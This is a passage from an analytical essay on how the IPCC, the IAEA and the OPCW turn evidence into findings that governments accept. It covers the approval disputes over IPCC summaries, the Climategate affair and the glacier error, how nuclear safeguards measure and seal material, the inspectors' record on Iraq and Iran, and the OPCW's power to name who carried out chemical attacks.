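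The procedure makes the claim of neutrality more believable in two ways. It ties governments to the findings, since a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as propaganda. *Governmental Approval* quotes a speech in which Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the panel from 2002 to 2015, told governments that they had "full ownership" of the contents. The procedure also limits what governments can do to the text. In the Associated Press's *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, an American scientist who co-led the group on climate impacts, said that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only take them out. Field simplified a little, because governments often get qualifications and footnotes added, but they cannot insert a finding that the chapters do not support.

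A summary written this way resembles the reluctant adviser in Calvert's model. Its warnings are persuasive because they have survived objections from oil exporters, but readers can infer little from what it leaves out. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over that year's UN climate talks, claimed that there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels to limit warming to 1.5°C. A spokesperson said it was quoting the science. Hai (2025) points out in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* that the latest mitigation summary had almost nothing on the subject. But during the summary's approval, Saudi Arabia and India had asked to remove a reference to phasing out fossil fuels, and China had asked to weaken it.

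### The country groupings of 2014

The best-documented dispute over the line between assessment and policy advice occurred in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment. The draft summary sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and plotted each group's emissions. The figures showed that emissions had levelled off in rich countries but grown fast in upper-middle-income countries, such as China.

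In 2014, governments were preparing to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year. The 1992 treaty had placed the main duties on a fixed list of developed countries, and a chart that grouped countries by current income suggested that the list was out of date. David Victor, who helped write the report, said in an interview for *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) that Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that objected to the chart.

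A smaller group of delegates and authors argued about the figures for three days. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, records both sides in its *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Opponents said that the World Bank had not designed its income categories for climate questions, that sorting countries by their income in a single year biased the results, and that income did not "capture history". The authors replied that researchers commonly use income, that it explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that four groups separated the countries best. Some opponents wanted to divide the world into developed and developing countries instead, but the authors objected that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low.

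On the last day the authors offered to keep roughly the same groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote. Several governments refused. The meeting then deleted three figures based on income, one showing emissions by region, and more than two paragraphs. It also removed references to the chapters that contained this material. Saudi Arabia still asked the panel to record its reservations about the income groups in the full report, according to the IPCC's minutes.

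Not every objection succeeded. Saudi Arabia and others also objected to a sentence attributing 80 per cent of the growth in emissions since 2000 to fossil fuels, and asked for it to cover a longer period. Pachauri warned the meeting that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction" of its duty. The final sentence attributes about 78 per cent of the growth since 1970 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, but it still says that the share since 2000 was similar.

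Three groups that had helped write the report drew different lessons in the journal *Science* that July. Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi wrote that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had worked on for years and agreed were robust. Victor would have liked a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists but could not imagine governments agreeing to it.

In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) defended the approval process, arguing that government ownership distinguishes the summary from any other technical report. They thought scientists and officials should talk earlier about how to present politically sensitive data. Victor called this too optimistic. The draft had received about 38,000 comments, but almost none had given any sign of the dispute that followed.

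Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-led the mitigation group, and his colleague Jan Minx took a third position. They compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Edenhofer said that the document had not become a summary by policymakers. But he also said that facts and values were entangled and that the panel had to find a way to present both.

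Dubash and colleagues are right that no grouping was neutral. A chart of recent growth by income draws attention to China, and a chart of emissions since 1850 draws attention to Europe and the United States. That was a reason to print both. Victor is also right to complain about the consensus rule, since the meeting dealt with a disagreement about presentation by removing information. The full report and its technical summary kept the deleted figures, but far fewer people read those documents.

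### How much governments change

To check whether Berlin was exceptional, Hai examined six summaries approved between 2013 and 2022. He recorded which governments asked to change each of 574 statements and which defended the draft, then placed the countries on a scale based on which others they sided with. A country's voting record in the UN General Assembly accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in these positions, and its total emissions for only 13 per cent. The main disagreement was therefore between old industrial powers and emerging ones. Large polluters and the small countries most at risk opposed each other less often.

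Hai also found that large polluters from opposite camps disagreed less over uncertain findings. He suggests that they share an interest in stressing doubt, and that once the science is firm they can only argue about who should pay. He calls this evidence suggestive. If he is right, better science will change the subject of governments' disputes without reducing them.

Crippa and Bayer examined an earlier stage, when governments send written comments on the draft summary. Governments sent 4,954 comments on the draft summary of the 2022 mitigation report. The report's authors acted on about 31 per cent, and about 8 per cent led to deletions. A government's comments succeeded more often when more of the authors responsible for a passage worked in its country. The United States and Germany, which had many authors, each succeeded with 37 per cent of their comments.

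Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, such as hopes of research funding or an official appointment. But when they surveyed 225 authors and randomly varied which government had supposedly sent a comment, the authors did not favour comments from their own government. Crippa and Bayer think the survey result differed because authors in the real process can share responsibility for their decisions. Countries with many climate scientists may also send better comments. In one of Crippa and Bayer's examples, the United States asked why solar and wind power with the same capacity had different shares of electricity production, and the authors made the caption clearer. It seems wrong to count this as political influence on the science.

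### The emails and the glaciers

The panel's worst crisis came from its scientists, not from governments. In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Several of the unit's researchers had written for the panel. In one email the unit's director, Phil Jones, promised to keep two papers he considered poor out of the next report, but the report discussed both. An inquiry led by the former civil servant Muir Russell concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt, but that they had not been open enough about their work.

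In January 2010 the panel admitted an error in its 2007 report on climate impacts, which had said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, though the largest would take centuries to melt. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. During the review, Japan's government had asked how certain the claim was, but the claim stayed in. Pachauri, the panel's chair, had made things worse by dismissing an Indian government paper that questioned the alarm about the glaciers as "voodoo science".

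The false date was deep in a chapter that governments had only accepted, not in the summary they had approved line by line. A short text that many hostile readers examine probably contains fewer errors, though this case doesn't show that diplomats are better than scientists at catching them.

Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review the panel. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall. But it found that review editors had not always made authors respond to criticism, that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements supported by little evidence, and that the panel had no policy on conflicts of interest. Over the next two years governments adopted one, along with a procedure for correcting errors, and created an executive committee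 that could act between sessions. The IPCC (2011) also revised its rules for reviewing drafts and choosing participants.

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues measured the damage among the American public in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013). Between late 2008 and early 2010, the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming fell from 83 to 74 per cent, and the share who believed it was happening fell from 71 to 57 per cent. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. The recession may explain part of the fall in belief. Public interest in the emails faded quickly. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found in 2014 that internet searches about them halved roughly every six days.

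Governments seem to have been less affected. In Cancún in December 2010, they formally adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, citing the same 2007 assessment. They may have trusted the panel or had no other source that all of them had already accepted. Nobody has established how far the reforms restored confidence.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The crisis and the Berlin dispute damaged different things. David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, offer a way of distinguishing them. They compared attempts to bring science to bear on environmental decisions and concluded that these tend to work when the people who will use the information believe three things about it:

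- it is credible, meaning that the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound;
- it is relevant to the decisions they have to make (Cash and colleagues call this "salience");
- it is legitimate, by which they mean that whoever produced it was unbiased and treated opposing interests fairly.

This is narrower than the usual meaning of legitimacy. Cash and colleagues argue that strength in one quality cannot make up for a serious lack of another. A flawless study has little effect if it comes after the decision, or if half the parties believe their rivals wrote it.

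Efforts to strengthen one quality can weaken another. Line-by-line approval makes the panel's summaries more legitimate to governments, but after Berlin some scientists found them less credible. Caution can make the panel's work less useful to planners. Its 2007 projections of sea-level rise left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not yet model them well. This protected the panel's credibility, but Michael Oppenheimer and other climate researchers objected that people planning coastal defences need to know about unlikely disasters. Mahony also discusses a later study by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, who looked at a range of the panel's projections and concluded that it tends to "err on the side of least drama".

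The framework describes such trade-offs well but predicts them less well. All three qualities depend on the audience, so the same change can please finance ministries and offend small island states. It is also easy to find all three in anything that has already succeeded. Liese and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that every audience needs all three, since ministry officials deferred to secretariats whether or not they thought them impartial between countries.

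### Whether an assessment can avoid values

The rule of neutrality depends on scientists being able to establish the facts and leave the values to governments. Philosophers of science have questioned whether they can since Richard Rudner's 1953 article *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices made earlier in the research, such as how to classify ambiguous data.

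The standard reply, which Richard Jeffrey gave in 1956, is that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. The panel tries to do this with a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Rudner had anticipated the reply and objected that scientists who state a probability of 66 per cent are still accepting the claim that this is the probability. He was right, but that judgement matters less when the panel also states how confident it is in the figure.

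Scientists must choose what to measure, and probabilities do not help them do so. To add up different greenhouse gases, they convert each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have a comparable effect. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down much sooner, so its equivalent depends on the period used. In the panel's 2013 science report, a tonne of methane equals 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 84 tonnes over 20 years. Switching to the shorter period triples the weight of methane from cattle and rice fields. No measurement can show which period is right, because the choice depends on how much one cares about the near future.

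In Berlin, Brazil proposed a footnote acknowledging that this choice involves value judgements. The agreed text instead contains a technical caveat that all such measures have "limitations and uncertainties".

Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch accept that facts and values cannot be fully separated. In their 2015 article *Cartography of pathways*, they propose that an assessment set out several routes, each based on values that the assessment's authors state openly. One route might protect economic growth, and another might avoid nuclear power. The authors then work out what each would cost, who would pay and what side effects it would have. If governments find the side effects unacceptable, they may revise their goals, and the authors repeat the analysis. The authors can thus acknowledge the values in their analysis and still leave the choice of route to governments.

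This is a better answer than claiming to have no values, but it depends on which routes the map shows. Many scenarios in the fifth assessment kept warming below 2°C by assuming that people would grow plants on a vast scale, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. Nobody had shown that this could work at such a scale. Critics such as Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson accused the modellers of telling governments what they wanted to hear, that they could still meet their targets. Mahony reports that national plans have since increasingly included the technology. He also cites Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen, who argue that the panel was making corridors as well as maps, because it left out routes that its economic models could not represent.

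Authors can state only the values they notice. A disagreement about nuclear power is easy to set out as two pathways, but an assumption that nearly every modeller shares, such as continued economic growth, is much harder to spot. Researchers have only recently begun to build scenarios without it.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

The panel's rule also rests on the belief that people will stop trusting scientists who recommend policies. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest only reported a finding, and the strongest endorsed specific policies. Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon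 dioxide from power plants. His credibility suffered only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. None of the versions changed trust in climate scientists in general.

Lindsey Beall and colleagues followed this up the same year with a study of 2,453 people that covered four topics, including flu and marijuana. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The effect depended largely on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or persuade it.

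Openness about values may also reduce credibility. Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) ran two online experiments about a scientist who assessed the risks of BPA, a chemical in plastics. Readers tended to find the scientist less credible when the scientist acknowledged personal values, but the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether the conclusion went against those values. This is a difficulty for Edenhofer and Kowarsch, although a panel that presents several sets of values may lose less credibility than a scientist who acknowledges one.

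Taking sides between politicians seems to reduce trust more than recommending a policy does. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In an experiment reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who were told about it trusted the journal much less, and scientists in general less, than those who were not. They also requested *Nature*'s articles on vaccines 38 per cent less often. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

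Many people outside the United States accept advocacy too. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries, and only 23 per cent thought that scientists should not advocate specific policies.

These results suggest that the panel could recommend more than it does without losing much public trust. But most of the experiments tested one message from one scientist, and all of them tested members of the public. The panel needs governments with opposed interests to agree, and any specific recommendation would put some of those governments in the same position as the Trump supporters in Zhang's study.

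### The timetable for the seventh assessment

Governments can also dispute an assessment without questioning any of its findings. The panel's leaders proposed that governments approve the three main reports of the seventh assessment in May, June and July 2028, in time for the global stocktake at the UN climate talks that November. The stocktake reviews progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda observed that governments do not normally negotiate such timetables.

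In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed, for the sixth time since 2024, to agree on publication dates for the panel's three reports. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and Iran among those that wanted to publish the reports on impacts and mitigation in 2029. Most developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three reports by 2028.

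Both sides defended their dates in the panel's own terms. Supporters of 2028 said the stocktake needs the latest science, while supporters of a later date said haste would harm scientific rigour and shut out poorer countries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) had already reported that both camps were appealing to inclusivity at a session in Lima.

Oil exporters make the second argument, but Kenya, which exports hardly any oil, also wanted more time. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) quotes its representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, as saying that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish new work before the deadlines and to take time off for unpaid writing. In October, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries came close to calling the argument a cover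 for oil exporters. Their letter, which AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes, criticised "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases".

As a compromise, Zambia proposed keeping the 2028 dates, avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. This would help to separate the two motives, because it should attract a government that cares mainly about participation but not one that wants to keep new findings out of the stocktake. The session ran past its scheduled close and ended without a deal. The overrun made it hard for smaller delegations to stay, although the dispute was partly about including them.

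The dispute had also held up the panel's budget. The United States, the panel's biggest funder, first stayed away from a session in February 2025. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027, which allows work on all the planned reports to continue, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). They again put off a decision on the timetable, until their next in-person meeting, planned for Singapore in March 2027. If the reports slip to 2029, governments will have to carry out the 2028 stocktake with assessments they approved between 2021 and 2023.

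## How inspectors turn measurements into findings about states

The climate panel can describe a problem without saying which government is at fault, but arms inspectors have to reach a finding about a particular country. The best-known inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to making bombs. Many proposals for inspecting AI development use the agency as their model. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections, known as safeguards.

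The agency cannot punish a country that breaks this promise. Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who interned in the section that trains inspectors, wanted to know how such an organisation could produce reports that compel people to act. In an interview with Ballesteros (2020), *Anna Weichselbraun on Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors*, she suggested looking at what people achieve by calling something technical or political. The inspectors work with kilograms and serial numbers for most of the process, and the question of a government's honesty comes up only near the end.

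### Counting the material

A government begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of each plant that holds it. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, count fuel rods, weigh containers and send small samples to laboratories. They then calculate how much material the plant cannot account for over a period, often a year:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

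Suppose a plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 210 kg left, but inspectors measure 206 kg. Someone may have taken the other 4 kg, or the measurements may be slightly off, since plutonium sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kg, a shortfall of 4 kg or more would appear about one year in eleven even if nothing were missing.

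Somebody therefore has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. An agency that tolerates false alarms 5 per cent of the time would investigate any gap above about 4.9 kg and would catch a theft of 8 kg about 85 per cent of the time, which is good enough for a small plant. But a large commercial plant can separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, and a 1 per cent error there is 80 kg. With the same tolerance for false alarms, inspectors would investigate only gaps above 132 kg, and their chance of noticing a missing 8 kg would be about 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

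Annual accounts are not enough to safeguard a large plant, so inspectors measure more often and use cameras and seals to find out whether anyone has moved material between visits. A seal is a small metal button that closes over a knotted wire. According to Weichselbraun's *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (2019), inspectors use about 22,000 of them a year. Technicians drop hot solder into each one, scratch it by hand and photograph the pattern, so that nobody can swap the seal for a copy. Each seal costs up to $40, of which $3 is for the metal and most is for this procedure. The procedure allows diplomats to treat whether a seal is intact or broken as a plain fact. The technicians trust the design because nobody has been caught defeating it. Outside experts object that this is weak evidence, since defeating a seal means tampering with it undetected.

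Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium. The particles can reveal how far someone has enriched the uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need. That share is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent.

### How much is enough for a bomb

The 8 kg in the example is the agency's own threshold for plutonium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) calls it a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing. The glossary also estimates how long a government would need to turn different materials into bomb parts: 7 to 10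 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These amounts and times determine how small a loss inspectors try to detect and how quickly they try to detect it.

Anyone can also use the fixed amounts to convert a stockpile into a number of bombs. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* gives the agency's estimate that Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, potentially enough for about ten weapons. The calculation is 440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25, or 10.6. Iranian engineers would still have to enrich the uranium further, turn it into metal and build a working device, so the figure is not an estimate of what Iran could do.

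Critics think the amounts are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are not technically defensible and should be about eight times smaller. This would lower the plutonium threshold to 1 kg. The criticism has some merit, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and later designs used less. But a 1 kg threshold would require many more inspections, and large plants could not measure accurately enough to meet it. The agency's figure is partly a compromise between safety and cost, which is easy to forget when it is listed in a table like a physical constant.

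### Who decides that a state has broken its promise

Until the 1990s inspectors mostly checked whether a government's declared material was still there. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. It had enriched uranium partly with a method from the 1940s that experts considered obsolete. Since then the agency's staff have also looked for material and plants that a government has not declared. They work out how it could plausibly obtain enough material for a bomb, and look for signs of this in satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

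This work depends much more on judgement. Weichselbraun told Ballesteros that governments have sometimes chosen routes to a bomb that IAEA engineers had dismissed as inefficient. Nobody can prove that a country has no hidden programme, and she found inspectors more comfortable with that uncertainty than the diplomats who read their reports. According to the IAEA glossary, staff assess the relevant facts about a country objectively and do not judge its intentions. Yet the agency may conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if it has found nothing that, "in its judgement, would give rise to a safeguards concern". In her doctoral thesis, quoted on the blog CaMP Anthropology, Weichselbraun reported that member governments viewed the contribution of the agency's analysts with "deep suspicion".

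Laboratory measurements cannot settle whether a state's explanation for them is good enough, so inspectors have to use discretion. In 2023, swabs from Iran's underground plant at Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared a level of 60 per cent. Iranian officials blamed a fluctuation that occurred while they were changing the plant's settings. The agency's staff judged this explanation "not inconsistent" with their information and asked no further questions for the time being.

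Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decide what they could verify and whether a government's explanations are credible. The director general reports their conclusions to the Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the board as 35 governments, 13 with seats because of their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two years. The board votes on whether the facts amount to non-compliance and whether to report the country to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose sanctions or authorise force. The agency's statute tells inspectors to report non-compliance, but in practice staff write of "failures" or "breaches" and leave the legal judgement to the board.

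The board has not been consistent in finding states non-compliant. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The agency's director general reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years, but the board waited until September 2005 to find it non-compliant, because European governments were negotiating with Tehran. There were good reasons to treat the two countries differently, since South Korea had come forward itself and the quantities were far too small for a weapon. South Korea is also an American ally. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, argued that the board should have found both countries non-compliant and could then have treated them differently.

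Even the meaning of a broken seal depends on the political situation. Weichselbraun points out that Iran removed seals from centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in July 2004 with little public reaction. When it removed seals from another plant in August 2005, after telling the agency that it would, the board held an emergency meeting and newspapers reported a showdown with the West. Iran said it was responding to broken promises by the Europeans. The physical evidence was the same both times, but by 2005 the talks had gone badly and Western governments interpreted the removal as defiance.

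### Iraq, where the inspectors were right

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The American government said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and its main evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and documents about buying uranium from Niger. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency examined both and concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, as Iraq claimed, and that the documents were forgeries. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

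Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. He was right about the agency's record before 1991, but by 2003 inspectors were much more likely to detect any violation, because they had spent years dismantling the old programme and could enter any site at short notice.

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. Its own investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

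Being right improved the agency's standing with most governments, though not with Washington. According to *The Washington Post*, American officials listened to ElBaradei's telephone calls, looking for grounds to remove him. They then opposed his third term but found too little support, and the board reappointed him in June 2005. That October he and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

The agency could not stop a government that was willing to act alone, but its findings made it harder for Washington to win Security Council votes for the war. A separate UN team under Hans Blix was looking for chemical and biological weapons, and its reports were more mixed. In January Blix had said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Supporters of the war quoted that remark and ignored his later requests for a few more months.

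### Iran after the vote of June 2025

Iran accuses the agency of helping to start a war. On 12 June 2025 the board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. According to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026), it did so because Iran had not cooperated fully since 2019 with questions about undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the vote. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

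Israel had prepared its attack for months, so the vote can hardly have caused it, but the vote provided a convenient justification. Within a week, the agency's current director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. This was consistent with the board's finding, which was about unanswered questions. But people who had seen "non-compliance" in the headlines could easily have assumed that inspectors had found a bomb programme. An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman told Grossi that his clarification came too late.

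Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in early July. In Cairo in September, the two agreed on how inspections might resume. According to an IAEA (2025) statement to the board, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November. They still could not enter the bombed ones. A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of bias. According to the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi noted in a letter that the attacks came less than 24 hours after the 2025 vote, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* lists further complaints, that the agency has never condemned the attacks and that Grossi has passed sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Such accusations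 go back to at least 1985, when, according to BASIC's *Echoes of the Past*, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation called the agency "strongly biased" for failing to act when Iraq bombed the unfinished reactor at Bushehr.

Grossi answered some of these criticisms at a press conference on 18 November 2026, reported by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran had accused him of ignoring its cooperation, and he replied that he could not ignore cooperation he was not getting. On the alleged double standard over Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, he said that Israel never joined the treaty, so there would be a double standard only if it had joined and he treated it differently. After the first strikes in 2025, he had also said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

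Grossi's reply about Israel is a fair defence of his own impartiality, because he holds each country to the obligations it already has. It does not address the resentment behind the charge, which is that joining the treaty exposes a country to inspections that countries outside it avoid. Only governments could change that. Iran's request for a condemnation is not absurd, because the board condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing an Iraqi reactor. But another condemnation would need a majority of the board's members, which Grossi can't supply.

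On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against. In a joint statement with Iran, they warned against "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany use the same vocabulary when they say that no "technical reason" prevents inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

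Grossi has proposed a series of small technical steps that could be taken before a political agreement, but Iranian officials insist on the agreement first. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would stay out until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the inspectors wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. This suspicion is hard to dismiss while the war continues. The board, which includes the United States, would learn from an inspector's report what had survived at a damaged plant, however neutral the inspector was.

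By mid-November 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, and Grossi said he could not tell anyone where the enriched uranium was. The agency therefore knows much less about Iran's uranium than it did before the 2025 vote, mainly because of the attacks and Iran's response to them. On 1 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres predicted that the wider impasse between Washington and Tehran would last a considerable time (The National, *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres*, 2026).

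### Evidence from members' spies

The agency has inspectors and buys satellite images. It has no spies, but several of its members do. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines what happens when a government discovers another country's secret plant. Publishing the evidence may show the other country who talked or which telephone line was tapped, but if the government keeps quiet, the plant goes unchallenged. The government can instead tell an international organisation that can analyse the information and act on it without sharing it more widely.

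Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that governments had disclosed to the agency and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to PoliSciData's summary, they found that members shared more once the agency got better at protecting secrets, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The second result is harder to attribute to the agency, because its protection of secrets improved after the Cold War, when several governments gave up weapons programmes for their own reasons. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers shared intelligence critical to verification, despite the risks to both sides.

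Secrecy makes it harder for the agency to look impartial. Starting in 2005, American officials showed the agency documents that described work on a missile warhead and were said to come from an Iranian laptop. Iran called them forgeries. The agency wanted Iran to answer the allegations in detail, but the governments that had supplied much of the material would not let it hand over copies. Iran could then object, with some justice, that it had to defend itself against evidence it had not been allowed to study.

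The agency's best protection is to treat a tip as a reason to look and to base its finding on what inspectors discover for themselves. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the following year and found particles of processed uranium that Iran never credibly explained. Turquzabad was one of the sites on which the agency based its June 2025 finding. The tip came from an enemy of Iran, but the sample results did not depend on Israel's honesty. By contrast, when the agency checked the Niger documents supplied by a member, it found that they were forged.

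Checking tips can't remove the bias in which ones inspectors receive. The United States and its allies have the best intelligence, and they choose which countries to watch and what to pass on. Carnegie and Carson's earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argues that governments trying to enforce the rules publicise violations selectively, because publicising too many can persuade others that cheating is common or that they need weapons of their own. Inspectors who apply the same test to every tip will still find more violations among the countries that Washington worries about. PoliSciData's summary calls this "subtle leverage".

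Information can also leak from inspectors to spies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The team had looked for chemical, biological and missile programmes since 1991, and many of its experts were on loan from governments. It never went back to Iraq, and the Security Council replaced it with a team led by Hans Blix, whose members were UN employees. Iran has accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of leaking secrets to Israel. It has not publicly proved this, but the history in Iraq makes the accusation easier to believe.

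### When inspectors name the culprit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans such weapons. Its founders modelled it on the nuclear agency, but since 2018 its staff have been able to publicly name whoever carried out a chemical attack in Syria, a power that the nuclear agency's staff do not use.

For years OPCW inspectors in Syria could report only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN team to identify those responsible, and the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, ended the team's work in November 2017 by vetoing its renewal. Britain then called a special conference of the OPCW's members, where no government has a veto. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds, to let the OPCW's secretariat identify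 perpetrators. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame.

Inspectors investigated an attack on Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels had held. Dozens of people died there on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before any inspector reached the scene. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding team, which had no mandate to assign blame, reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

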